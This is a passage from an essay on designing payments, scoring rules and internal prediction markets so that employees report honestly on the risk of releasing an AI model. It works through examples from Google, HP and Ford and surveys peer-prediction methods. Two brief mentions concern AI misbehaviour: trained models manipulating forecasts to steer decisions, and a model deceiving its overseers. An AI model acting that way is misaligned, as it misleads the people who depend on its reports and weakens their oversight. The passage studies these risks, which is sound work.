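In the running example, let one unit be worth $1 million. A 1% share then pays the adviser $100,000 after a trouble-free release, costs him $900,000 after an incident, and pays nothing after a hold. His expected pay from a release is positive only if the risk is below 10%, so he recommends what the developer would choose. To avoid collecting money from him, the developer can add $900,000 to every result. He then gets $1 million after a trouble-free release, $900,000 after a hold and nothing after an incident.

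The Brier reward with a flat 0.91 for a hold also pays the forecaster a share of the result. A safe release pays 0.96 more than an incident after a forecast of 2%, and 0.84 more after a forecast of 8%, so a forecaster who reports a lower risk takes a larger share. This works because a release has only two possible outcomes, so the average payoff determines the probability of an incident.

To use a share, the developer has to put a monetary value on an incident, including harm to outsiders, which ordinary shares in the company may not reflect. The share also reduces the influence of an adviser's personal stake without removing it. For example, an adviser with a 1% share and a $20,000 bonus for a release will recommend releasing at any risk below 12%.

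*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that the developer can add a small accuracy payment if it knows that the options always differ in value by some minimum amount. In the running example, once an evaluator has seen all three signals, a release is worth at least 7.5 more or at least 7.5 less than a hold. If he has a 1% share, an accuracy payment of less than 0.075, or $75,000, can't change his recommendation. But if the risk could be anywhere near 10%, the difference in value could be close to zero, and no amount would be safe to add.

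With several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer's result still applies to an expert if the others' evidence doesn't rule out any belief he might hold about the options. The developer can give each expert a share, which makes honesty an equilibrium. In the running example, employees with no other stake would then have the same interests as the developer, and the two-report rule would need no further payments.

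However, experts must not profit from a bad result. A red-teamer who earned a bonus whenever a released model caused an incident would have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw, because a warning might stop the release and cost her the bonus.

The developer also can't pay people according to how much their reports changed its mind. It must pay the same amount on average for any two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected payoffs and the same expectations about colleagues' evidence, even if one changed the estimates for every option and the other changed none. The developer can instead decide in advance who is likely to have useful evidence and offer those people larger shares.

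Oesterheld and Conitzer give an exception for cases where one expert's report settles the decision. If that expert knows the best option and the developer always follows his advice, the developer can pay a second expert by the Brier score for predicting the result, because her forecast doesn't affect the choice. A developer could similarly collect forecasts after irrevocably deciding to release. These would be useful for monitoring the model or judging the forecasters, but would come too late to inform that decision.

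### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes zero-sum competition between two or more forecasters. Each receives her own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the developer towards an option that is easier to predict, because doing so raises everyone's score equally. Unlike schemes that compare reports only with each other, this one still needs an outcome to score the forecasts against.

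In Hudson's main version, the developer uses the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose two employees believe the risk is 15%, but one reports 9%. The developer releases the model, and the false forecast has an expected penalty 0.0036 higher than the honest one. On average, the employee who lied therefore pays her colleague 0.0036 times the weight.

Zero-sum scoring also discourages the two forecasters from forcing a hold to avoid being scored. If both believe the risk is 8% but report 11%, the developer holds the model and neither receives anything. Either could instead report 8%, get the model released and expect to win 0.0009 times the weight from the other. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes its preferred option and the forecasts for that option are honest. The decision-maker doesn't need to release at random or put a value on each outcome.

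But the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, whereas a developer consults several employees because they have seen different things. Suppose in the running example that two of three employees see a worrying signal and report 16%, and the third reports 2%. A developer that used the most favourable forecast would release, even though the three reports combined imply a risk of 19.5%. If everyone were honest, the developer would hold the release only when all three employees were worried, which happens in 2.5% of cases, but it should hold the release in 14%.

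When forecasters have different evidence, they also regain a reason to influence the decision. An employee who expects a better-informed colleague to beat her after a release would prefer a hold, because then neither pays. An employee with a $20,000 bonus at stake could still find it worthwhile to lose the competition.

Hudson tested the method by training AI models in a simple artificial environment. Zero-sum training made their forecasts more accurate, improved the resulting decisions and could remove manipulation the models had already learned. Hudson did not test the method on employees who have different evidence or whose bonuses depend on the decision.

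## Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance at 20% expects to gain by buying below 20 cents or selling above it, so the company can read the price as a probability. Unlike Hudson's competing forecasters, who submit their numbers separately, employees can see the current forecast and profit by correcting it. For a release decision, the contract might pay $1 if a severity-one incident (the most serious grade) occurs within 90 days of release. The company would cancel all trades if it held the model back.

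### How the market maker turns trades into a probability

An ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller at the same moment, which is a problem when only a dozen people trade. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which software always offers to buy or sell and adjusts the price after each trade. Each contract that someone buys multiplies the odds of the event by e^(1/b). The company chooses b, and a larger b means that it takes more money to move the price. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ and keeps her contracts ends up with:

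- b × ln(p₁/p₀) if the incident happens
- b × ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] if it doesn't

These amounts are the logarithmic score for her forecast minus the score for the previous price. If she trades once and has no other stake, she does best by moving the price to the probability she believes is right.

Suppose in the running example the price starts at 5%, b is $1,000 and the company has already decided to release. Ann has seen a worrying signal and puts the risk at 15.6%. She buys 1,253 contracts for $118, which moves the price to 15.6%. She gains $1,135 if there is an incident and loses $118 if there isn't, for an average gain of $77. A second worried employee can infer from the price what Ann saw, and he moves it to 39.2%. The third employee saw nothing worrying and sells until the price falls to 19.5%, which is the correct pooled risk. In return for this information, the company risks losing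 up to about $3,000.

A prediction market's price is right only if each trader knows which evidence the price already includes. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated trades. If three neighbours have heard about the same test and each trades as if the others hadn't, the price includes that evidence three times.

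### Forecasts of deadlines and sales

In the 1990s, Gerhard Ortner ran a market at Siemens on whether a software project would meet its deadline. Traders predicted it would definitely be late, although the company's planning tools suggested it could finish on time. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists this among the successes, but a single project can't show how often such a market would be right.

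*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 markets at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, mostly on a product's monthly sales three months ahead. Chen and Plott divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and created a contract for each. They chose traders mainly from marketing and finance because these staff were likely to know different things about customers and prices. To keep trading active, they added about five people from HP's laboratories who knew little about the products. Each market was open at lunchtime and in the evening for a week, and between 7 and 26 people traded.

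HP had an official forecast in eight of the cases, and the market was more accurate in six of them. Most of the gains were small. The markets' average error across the eight was 20%, against 22% for the official forecasts, and in the worst case the market missed by 56% and the official forecast by 60%. The official forecast was also a weak benchmark in one respect, because HP used it to set quotas and pay as well as to predict sales. At Intel, a related betting mechanism beat the official sales forecast 59% of the time, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*.

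The largest study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), covers Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a basic-materials company. Koch appears as "Firm X" in the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015).

| Company | Traders | Markets | Forecast used for comparison | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2005–07 | 1,465 | 270 | ranges set by in-house experts | 27% |
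| Ford, 2010 | 902 | 149 | official sales forecast | 26% |
| Koch, 2008–13 | 57 | 1,345 | ranges and midpoints set by in-house experts | 8–9% |

The comparisons cover only some of the markets, such as those on demand at Google and on sales at Ford. Squaring the errors also makes the gains look larger, since a 26% reduction in squared error means the typical miss was about 14% smaller. Ford's is the most demanding comparison, because its experts forecast sales for a living and the company plans production around their figures. But it covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and if the market and the experts were equally accurate, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

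### Optimism about the employer

Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, especially about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that projects priced at a 50% chance of finishing on time did so only about a quarter of the time. They found no significant optimism about product quality or demand, and traders were slightly too pessimistic about outside news. When Google's share price rose 2%, market prices for outcomes good for Google were 3 to 4 percentage points higher, an effect that faded within days.

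In Google's prediction markets, people working on a project and their friends made 10% of trades and tended to take the optimistic side. They may have wanted to impress management or had too much faith in their team. Software engineers at headquarters who had been at the company longer were less optimistic and made more money, partly by trading against them. New employees were more optimistic than others.

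By the end of the study, the optimistic bias in Google's market had essentially disappeared. Experienced traders bet against some of the market's biases, and people who had done badly were less likely to keep trading. An AI developer could hope for the same improvement if its staff traded often and soon learned whether they were right.

### Why managers lost interest

Google launched its first internal market, Prophit, in April 2005. Staff bet play money for a chance to win prizes totaling $10,000 a quarter, and the markets covered over 60% of the company's quarterly objectives. Google had missed one objective, hiring a senior executive, for six quarters in a row, and traders bet heavily that it would miss it again. One of the company's senior executives joked to all staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans for the post and filled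 it that quarter.

Prophit nevertheless closed in 2011, after most of the people behind it had moved on. Google had planned to turn it into a public product, but US gambling law was an obstacle and lobbying in Washington failed (Schwarz, 2024, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*).

Dan Schwarz tried a similar idea around 2019 at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. Engineers there disagreed about which projects would prevent the most collisions, so he built a prototype in which they forecast the company's safety metrics. He showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him, but none backed the project. One vice-president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions share safety information, but objected that his own division was trying to restrict it.

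Schwarz returned to Google and in April 2020 launched a second market, Gleangen. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees had placed a bet, but he struggled to get the forecasts to influence decisions. Managers who planned purchases for data centres mostly accepted that a market would improve their forecasts. But they were under more pressure to make the planning process transparent and easy to adjust than to improve its forecasts, and Gleangen threatened to disrupt that process. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that employees saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to the prices. Google later gave the project permanent staff, who in August 2024 were still trying to make it useful to senior management.

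Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest that executives may prefer a vague measure of their own performance, or may already know the bad news and not want staff to know it too. Executives would have both reasons to object to a market on a model release. If hundreds of employees had seen a price that implied a 25% chance of a serious incident, the company would find it hard to explain afterwards why it released the model.

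Anthropic also has an internal market. Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it at a conference in 2024 and said it had a "focus on decision-makers", according to Schwarz. According to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*, The Information later reported that employees at Anthropic and Google can bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Neither account gives results or mentions a contract on release risk. The three-month question in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey could have become a contract if the company had named someone to judge the answer.

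### Few traders, and some with influence over the result

HP got useful sales forecasts from as few as seven traders, so a small market can work. But sales depend on many scattered facts about customers and competitors, whereas only three people may have the evidence about a dangerous flaw. An automated market maker lets those three trade whenever they like, though it also lets someone with a stake in the decision move the price cheaply.

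Suppose the price has correctly reached 19.5% and a product manager will earn a $20,000 bonus if the company releases the model. Just before the market closes, she sells enough contracts to push the price below the 10% bar. She expects to lose about $40 on the trade. To make her expected loss match her bonus, the company would have to raise b from $1,000 to about $500,000 and accept a possible loss of $1.5 million on one contract.

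Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that manipulation can attract better-informed traders, who profit by reversing it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite one laboratory experiment in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate and another in which their effect depended on how the traders' signals were related. At Google, enough knowledgeable people worked outside each project team to offset its optimism, but a developer with three informed employees may have nobody left to correct the price. It could at least base its decision on the average price over the last half of the trades, as Chen and Plott did, so that a single late sale would matter less.

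Employees can also influence the outcomes they bet on. Ann would collect $1,253 if the company classified a borderline event as severity one, and a colleague who had sold contracts would want it classified as severity two. To keep the people who grade incidents free of such stakes, the company has to bar them from the market, even though they may know a lot about the risk.

Serious incidents are also rare, which makes it hard for traders to learn. In the running example, the models that a well-informed developer releases have an average risk of about 1.3%. With ten releases a year, staff would see one incident about every eight years. Google's traders saw their bets settled every quarter, and their optimism still took time to wear off. The markets at Google and Koch also tended to slightly underprice events that traders considered unlikely. The same bias in an incident contract would make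 a release look safer than it is.

A developer could settle the contract at the market's own closing price instead of waiting for an incident, but many different prices can then sustain themselves. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compare the result to a beauty contest in which each person tries to guess what the others will choose. Ford settled its markets on new car features this way after the first two weeks.

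### What an "if released" price measures

Holding the release cancels all trades, so traders care only about cases where the company goes ahead. In those cases, the model may look much safer than it does now.

Suppose Ann is the only one of the three examiners who trades. After the market closes, the company will collect all three signals and hold the release if at least two are worrying. Before Ann trades, the contract should cost about 1.3 cents, because that is the average risk of models released under this rule. Ann has seen a worrying signal, so she puts this model's risk at 15.6%. But the company will release it only if both her colleagues saw nothing worrying, in which case the risk is 2.5%. She therefore raises the price only to 2.5 cents.

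That price is a correct forecast of what will happen if the company applies its rule. But if an executive reads it as the risk of releasing the model and skips the other two reports, he will approve a launch with a 15.6% risk.

Comparing two contracts can be just as misleading. Suppose the flaw lets outsiders steal the model whether or not the company releases it. Before anyone learns the signals, a contract on theft "if released" would cost 1.3 cents and one on theft "if held" would cost 28 cents, because the company holds the model back mainly when the evidence looks bad. Releasing appears to cut the risk by 27 percentage points, although it has no effect on theft.

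Proponents of decision markets, including Hanson, reply that this gap appears only when the decision depends on something the traders don't know. The company can close it by publishing its evidence before it reads the price, or by letting the decision-makers and their advisers trade too. In the example, if everyone knew all three signals and the company learned nothing afterwards, the "if released" price would match the risk of releasing. The company can also make a small share of decisions at random and settle contracts only in those cases, so that a release no longer implies that the evidence looked good.

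The reply is right about the cause, but the remedies are difficult for an AI developer to apply. Test results often arrive shortly before a launch, and the company may have good reasons to limit who sees them. Random releases carry the dangers described in the previous section. If the company decides from the price alone, a trader still earns nothing for a warning that leads to a hold. Someone who knows that the risk is 19.5% could instead buy until the price rises from 5% to just under 10%, so that the release goes ahead, and expect to make about $90.

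A contract on what an outside red team will find, like the forecasts suggested in the previous section, avoids both problems because it settles no matter what the company decides.

### Rules against betting outside the company

In December 2025, four accounts on Polymarket, a public betting site, together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information reported suspicions that some people making such bets worked at the companies concerned. Kubinec doubted that an OpenAI employee would risk such a valuable job for a few thousand dollars. But larger winnings were possible, since bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week, according to The Information.

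Companies have been extending their insider trading bans to cover prediction markets. In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, which links the case to bets on prediction markets, the engineer allegedly used internal tools to see confidential data for "Year in Search".

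Bans on using confidential information to bet in outside markets help a developer that wants honest risk assessments. An employee who has bet on a launch date has a stake in the release that her employer can't see, so the employer can't deduct it from her accuracy payment or allow for it when reading her forecast. But staff in an internal market also bet using confidential information, so the company has to permit internal trades explicitly. Play money or small prizes make it easier to keep those trades separate from outside gambling.

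The internal price is also confidential information. If the contract on a serious incident jumps from 3 to 20 cents, anyone who sees it learns that the launch may be delayed and could trade on that knowledge on Polymarket. Google faced a similar problem with its shares, so it decided not to run markets on the results that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI developer could limit the incident market to people who already know about the tests, but would then lose many of the outside traders who might correct an insider's bias.

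## Scoring reports when no outcome will be seen

Accuracy payments and prediction markets need a known outcome to determine payouts. If a developer holds a release, it usually doesn't find out whether the release would have caused harm. Even if it goes ahead, it may learn little when the feared harm is rare. Suppose employees disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.1% per release. The probability of 100 releases without a catastrophe is 37% if the chance is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%, so even that long record would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

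A harm could also be so large that nobody would be left to pay for the warning. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that an employee who expects to be paid only if the firm survives has a reason to report no risk of its collapse.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms that compare reports with each other rather than with an outcome. Most of them assume that respondents care only about the payment, but employees asked about a release usually care what happens to their answers.

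### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. Like the bets on colleagues' signals described earlier, it relies on an employee's own evidence changing what she expects others to have seen.

In the running example, a worried employee puts the chance that a given colleague is also worried at 27.8% (0.156 × 0.7 + 0.844 × 0.2), while an employee with a clean signal puts it at 21.0%.

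The developer asks each employee only whether she is worried. It treats "worried" as a 27.8% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will also say "worried", and "fine" as a 21.0% forecast. It then applies the Brier score to that forecast, using the colleague's report as the outcome. If it pays $1,000 times 1 minus the squared error, the payments are:

| Her report | Colleague reports "worried" | Colleague reports "fine" |
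|---|---|---|
| "Worried" | $478 | $923 |
| "Fine" | $375 | $956 |

If her colleague is truthful, a worried employee earns $799 on average by saying so and $795 by saying "fine". An employee with a clean signal earns $834 on average by telling the truth and $830 by lying. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, provided that nobody has another stake.

The incentive to report honestly is weak, because a worrying signal raises an employee's estimate of the chance that a colleague is also worried by only seven percentage points. If two worried reports stop the release, a product manager who cares only about a $20,000 release bonus gains about $6,700 on average by hiding her worrying signal. To outweigh that gain, the developer would have to multiply the scoring payments by about 1,450. Her pay could then vary by $840,000, depending partly on one colleague's report.

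The developer also has to know what employees expect of each other. With these payments, anyone who puts the chance of a worried colleague above 24.4% can expect to earn more by answering "worried". If office gossip raised everyone's estimate of that chance by four percentage points, even employees with clean signals could expect to earn more by answering "worried".

There are also equilibria in which employees ignore what they saw. If everyone says "fine" regardless, each receives a certain $956, compared with an average of $826 when everyone is honest. A lone employee who says "worried" gets $923, so she has no reason to switch. Everyone saying "worried" is an equilibrium too, but it pays only $478, so employees who coordinate their answers earn the most by agreeing on the one that gets the model released.

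Some later mechanisms use many similar questions to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. In a 2013 design by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, two people gain when their answers to the same question match and lose when their answers to different questions match. If both always say "fine", their answers match equally often in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest examiners in the running example would match 67.5% of the time on the same question and 65.1% on different ones, so they would earn a little. This design could suit a batch of similar safety tests, but a release decision often depends on one unusual finding.

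### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the developer to know what employees expect of each other. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k receives this score:

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j × ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of people who give answer j, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and p_j is her own prediction for answer j. The first part is positive if her answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

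Suppose several hundred people examine the model independently, each with the same chances of seeing a worrying signal as in the running example. If they are honest, those who are worried predict that 27.8% of the group will say "worried", and the others predict 21.0%.

| | If the flaw exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share "worried" | 70% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 25.5% | 22.2% |
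| Points for answering "worried" | +1.01 | −0.10 |
| Points for answering "fine" | −0.91 | +0.03 |
| Points for predicting 27.8% | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| Points for predicting 21.0% | −0.55 | 0.00 |

A worried employee thinks there is a 15.6% chance that the flaw exists. She expects to score an average of +0.07 points for answering "worried" and −0.12 for answering "fine". An employee with a clean signal expects +0.01 for "fine" and −0.08 for "worried". Each expects her own answer to be more common than predicted, because people who saw something different will underestimate how many give it.

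This reasoning requires everyone to start from the same prior and draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. The group must also be large enough that one answer has little effect on the shares. Lehmann notes that researchers could use the predictions to check whether priors are the same, but no study has reported doing so. Data from other forecasting studies show that priors often differ widely.

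A team of five that shares an office and a test report violates these assumptions. Suppose the report is alarming and all five predict that only 1% of answers will be "fine". If one person says "fine" anyway, 20% of the answers are "fine", which is 20 times the predicted share. Her answer earns her 3 points, and she loses only about 0.4 on her prediction. Leaving her own answer out of the count would stop this, and Lehmann describes versions of the serum that work with three people. But if all five rely on the same report, they learn almost nothing new about their colleagues' answers from their own, and they may also have agreed on an answer beforehand.

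### Markets and groups that need fewer assumptions

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the predictions with a bet. Each person answers yes or no, and the organizer draws a random price for an asset whose value is the share of people who said yes. Those who said yes may buy it, and those who said no may sell it. In the running example, a worried employee expects the asset to be worth 27.8 cents and an employee with a clean signal expects 21.0 cents, so at a price of 24 cents both expect to profit from an honest answer. The organizer doesn't need to know anyone's prior, and a modified version works with four people. But staff must have roughly the same prior, and the question must have only two answers. If everyone gives the same answer, nobody trades or earns anything. The reward is small because honest people trade only when the price falls between their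 two expectations. With an asset worth up to $1,000, each would earn an average of $2.32.

In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the organizer randomly divides people into groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. The organizer doesn't need to know the participants' priors, and participants can report probabilities instead of choosing between fixed answers. Collusion is also harder, since one person has little influence over a median. But evidence that few people have may not affect the other group's median. Suppose an employee believes there is a 16% chance that a flaw exists, and she is paid under the Brier score for predicting the median of a large group whose members honestly report their own estimates. That median will be about 16% if the flaw exists and 2% if it doesn't, so she expects 4% on average and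 does best by reporting 4% instead of the 16% she believes.

The answer would be different if the people she had to predict had pooled their evidence. With enough independent examiners, their forecast would be close to 100% if the flaw existed and close to zero otherwise, so she would expect it to average 16% and would report that. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses this idea. People revise a public forecast one after another, and the market has a small chance of closing after each revision. The organizer pays the last few people a flat fee and everyone else for moving the forecast towards the final one. Nobody has to observe the outcome or predict how colleagues will answer, and people who all report the same number earn nothing by doing so.

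The final forecaster must have enough evidence that earlier participants could not see. Suppose the forecast starts at 5%, Ann has a clean signal, and payments use the earlier market's $1,000 scale. If only one examiner follows her, she earns an average of $13 by honestly lowering the forecast to 1.9%, but $49 by raising it to 15.6% and misleading him. If three examiners follow, lying earns her only $3 on average, because their evidence outweighs hers. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a general guarantee that requires at least 12 further examiners for signals of this quality, though fewer can be enough in a particular case. Everyone must also share a prior, and their evidence must be independent given whether the flaw exists, so a second opinion based on the same test report wouldn't count.

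### Experiments with these payments

In 2014, Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction with online workers in a repeated game. Each player received one of two signals, saw what each combination of reports would pay, and reported one of two answers. According to Lehmann, players quickly settled on untruthful answers that paid more, while a control group that received a fixed payment was more honest. The setup favoured the fixed payment, because repetition made it easy to coordinate and telling the truth took no effort. But colleagues who assess one model after another would also have many chances to learn which answers are rewarded.

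The best-known field study of the truth serum had a more encouraging result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) reports an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about research practices such as selective reporting. The truth-telling incentive increased admissions, especially for practices that respondents considered less defensible. Lehmann reports that a similar survey in 2021 had similar results.

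The psychologists didn't have to understand the formula. The researchers gave them a link to Prelec's paper and told them that the scoring rewarded truthful answers with money for charity. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", since people may become more honest simply because they believe the claim. The survey also asked how many people would refuse to admit what they had done. If respondents expected many false answers, honesty was not guaranteed to earn the most.

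The claim that truth pays best can have a large effect. In an experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but they gave 44% when the question was real. Those who were told that truth paid best answered 47%. In a study of votes on charitable donations by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, 81% voted yes hypothetically and 40% when the vote was real. The claim lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and it worked only on women and inexperienced respondents. An AI developer's staff may well check whether the claim is true, and if it isn't, they have less reason to believe the next one.

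Aurélien Baillon and two colleagues tested a related mechanism, peer betting, after fully explaining the payments. Participants tried to identify the right one of two boxes and could do extra work to collect evidence. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of this work than those on fixed pay, but less than those who bet on the true answer. In a separate study, peer betting increased admissions of breaking infectious-disease guidance by 10%. But Lehmann also reports that a Bayesian market made no difference to truthfulness in one study, and that a follow-up to a truth-serum experiment on philosophical questions found no effect.

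Karger and colleagues' experiment on reciprocal scoring is closer to risk assessment. They gave 1,284 online participants ten forecasting tasks and told one group that its pay depended on predicting the forecasts of a highly skilled team. This group was significantly more accurate than people on fixed pay and slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than people scored against real outcomes. The participants were ordinary members of the public who could reasonably assume that the skilled team knew more than they did, whereas a red-teamer who has found something nobody else knows about would know more than the team.

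Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these mechanisms for business or policy. Baillon thinks Bayesian markets are most useful for questions that take effort to answer but are not sensitive. He expects them to work less well when people fear their answers could be used against them or have other reasons to lie, both of which are likely before a release.

### Scoring against a later test

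A developer can avoid many of these problems by scoring employees' forecasts of an independent measurement, such as the result of the outside red-team test suggested earlier. Even a poor measurement will do. Suppose the red team flags 60% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. An employee who puts the risk of a flaw at 15.6% should forecast a 13.6% chance of a flag, and one who puts it at 1.9% should forecast 6.1%. The developer can recover each risk estimate by subtracting 0.05 from the forecast and dividing by 0.55.

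Under the Brier score, scoring reports against this red team's findings makes a lie cost 0.55², or 30%, of what it would cost if the developer could observe the flaw itself. The figure is 25% when reports are scored against a colleague's honest report, so using the red team penalizes lying slightly more. It also prevents employees from improving their scores by agreeing on what to say. If a red team flagged only 15% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones, the figure would fall to 1%, and the payments would have to be 100 times as large to compensate.

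Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, proves a more general version of this for an expert who must also put in effort to learn anything. If repeated measurements could distinguish every state of the world, the employer can motivate any investigation that it could motivate by observing the truth, even if each measurement is only slightly informative. But the cost of doing so can grow without limit as the measurement gets noisier.

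The best test for paying experts may not be the best one for making the decision. In Xia's example, one test gives a particular result 70% of the time in one state and 30% in the other, while a second gives it 50% and 20% of the time. Incentives always cost less with the first test. Suppose two red-team tests flag flawed and sound models at these rates. In the running example, a developer that relied only on the 70/30 test would gain about 0.30 per decision, compared with 0.35 from the 50/20 test, which raises fewer false alarms.

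A single test also limits what the developer can ask about. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) considers an expert who is uncertain about a rate, such as the share of patients a drug helps. The employer can elicit only the expert's average estimate of the rate with one independent trial, but can also elicit the variance with two. No finite number of trials is enough to elicit the median.

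Suppose one engineer is certain that 10% of attacks on the model will succeed. Another thinks there is a 10% chance that every attack will succeed and a 90% chance that none will. Both give any single attack a 10% chance of success, but the first gives two attacks a 1% chance of both succeeding, while the second gives them a 10% chance. A developer that scores forecasts for both attempts together can tell these engineers apart, which matters when it is deciding whether to test further.

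The test must also cover the harms employees are worried about. If the red team looks only for cyberattack skills, an employee who has evidence that the model deceives its overseers earns nothing for reporting it. The developer could instead investigate a few randomly chosen reports thoroughly and scale up their scores to make up for the reports it doesn't check. Chen and colleagues do this for randomly chosen options.

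### Truth-serum surveys for insuring AI developers

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum to set government charges on AI developers. Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers little reason for caution. Under Trout's plan, the government would insure developers against these disasters and charge them a fee for each large training run. Experts, including the insured developers, would estimate the probability of each type of disaster in a regular survey. The government would put a value on the damage and set the fees.

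Under the plan, a developer's staff could reveal what their private evidence implies about the risk without disclosing details that would help an attacker, which is an advantage over asking developers to open their files. But a developer saves money by understating the risk. Suppose the government sets the fee by averaging 100 estimates and multiplying the result by $100 billion. A respondent who lowers her estimate by five percentage points cuts the fee by $50 million.

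Trout suggests making the truth-serum payments much larger or leaving a developer's own estimate out of the calculation of its fee. If the government leaves the estimate out, the developer no longer gains by understating the risk. But it can raise its rivals' fees by overstating the risk, as Trout recognizes. He presents this as a reason for developers not to collude, but the truth-serum payments would still have to be large enough to outweigh the incentive to exaggerate.

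Trout also wants most respondents to be independent experts, so that everyone can expect the majority to be honest. This makes it harder to reward insiders for evidence that outsiders lack. Suppose five of 100 respondents work for developers and know of a serious danger, while the other 95 have no access to the evidence. If the group predicts that 10% will answer "high risk" and only the five insiders do, their answer is half as common as predicted and scores −0.69. "Low risk" would have scored about +0.05. An insider who expects this can score higher by hiding what she knows. Insiders and outsiders form beliefs differently, so the serum's assumptions no longer hold. Baillon notes that the serum can be used with both experts and non-experts if each group is offered separate answers, but the organizer must then get people to say honestly which group they belong to.

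To prevent collusion, Trout recommends modest rewards for whistleblowers and heavy fines. He would also bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, because the results would let them predict the answers without using their own evidence. But participants could instead use large surveys of AI researchers published by other organizations, including one that Trout cites.

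Trout acknowledges that the truth serum needs more testing and cites Weaver and Prelec's experiments as encouraging. Participants in those experiments had small sums at stake, and most had only the experimenters' word that honesty paid best. The government could start more safely by asking developers and outside experts to forecast test results due within the year and scoring those forecasts directly. It would still need to judge separately how the test results relate to the probability of a disaster.

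## Where money cannot represent what is at stake

Most of the payments described so far assume transferable utility, which combines several claims that can each fail in a release decision. A dollar must be worth the same to an employee whether or not the model causes an incident, and whether she stands to win ten dollars or lose a million. It must also be worth as much to her as to her colleagues, and enough money must be able to make up for any harm.

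### When an incident changes what money is worth

Suppose a dollar received after an incident is worth only a fraction k of a dollar received otherwise. The employer might be insolvent and pay only part of what it owes, or the disaster might leave little worth buying. An employee who believes the risk is p still chooses the report r that minimizes her expected Brier penalty, but she gives the penalty after an incident only k times its usual weight:

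kp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The derivative with respect to r is zero when kp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which gives

r = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If she believes the risk is 10%, she reports about 5% when k is 0.5 and about 1% when k is 0.1. If money would be worthless after an incident, she reports zero unless she is certain that one will happen. Every proper scoring rule has this problem. Dividing kp and 1 − p by their sum gives two weights that add up to 1, so she acts exactly like someone who believes the risk is r and values money equally in both cases. (This assumes that the payment is too small to change k.)

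In the running example, an employee who has seen a worrying signal believes the risk is 15.6%. With k at 0.5, she reports 8.4%, which is below the developer's 10% bar. An employee can also overstate the risk. If she would lose her job and savings after an incident, she would need money more than usual, and with k at 3 she would report a 10% risk as 25%.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) that what an expert already has at stake in an event affects the results of scoring rules, lotteries and promises to pay a fixed sum if the event occurs. Offering more bets doesn't help. A report of 5% could come from someone who believes the risk is 5% and values money equally whether or not an incident occurs, or from someone who believes the risk is 34% and values money a tenth as much if an incident occurs. Both would make the same choices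 in every small bet on an incident. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed more generally in *The Impossibility of Experimental Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities* (1995) that if the value of money depends on the event in an unknown way, a person's choices among bets can't reveal what she believes.

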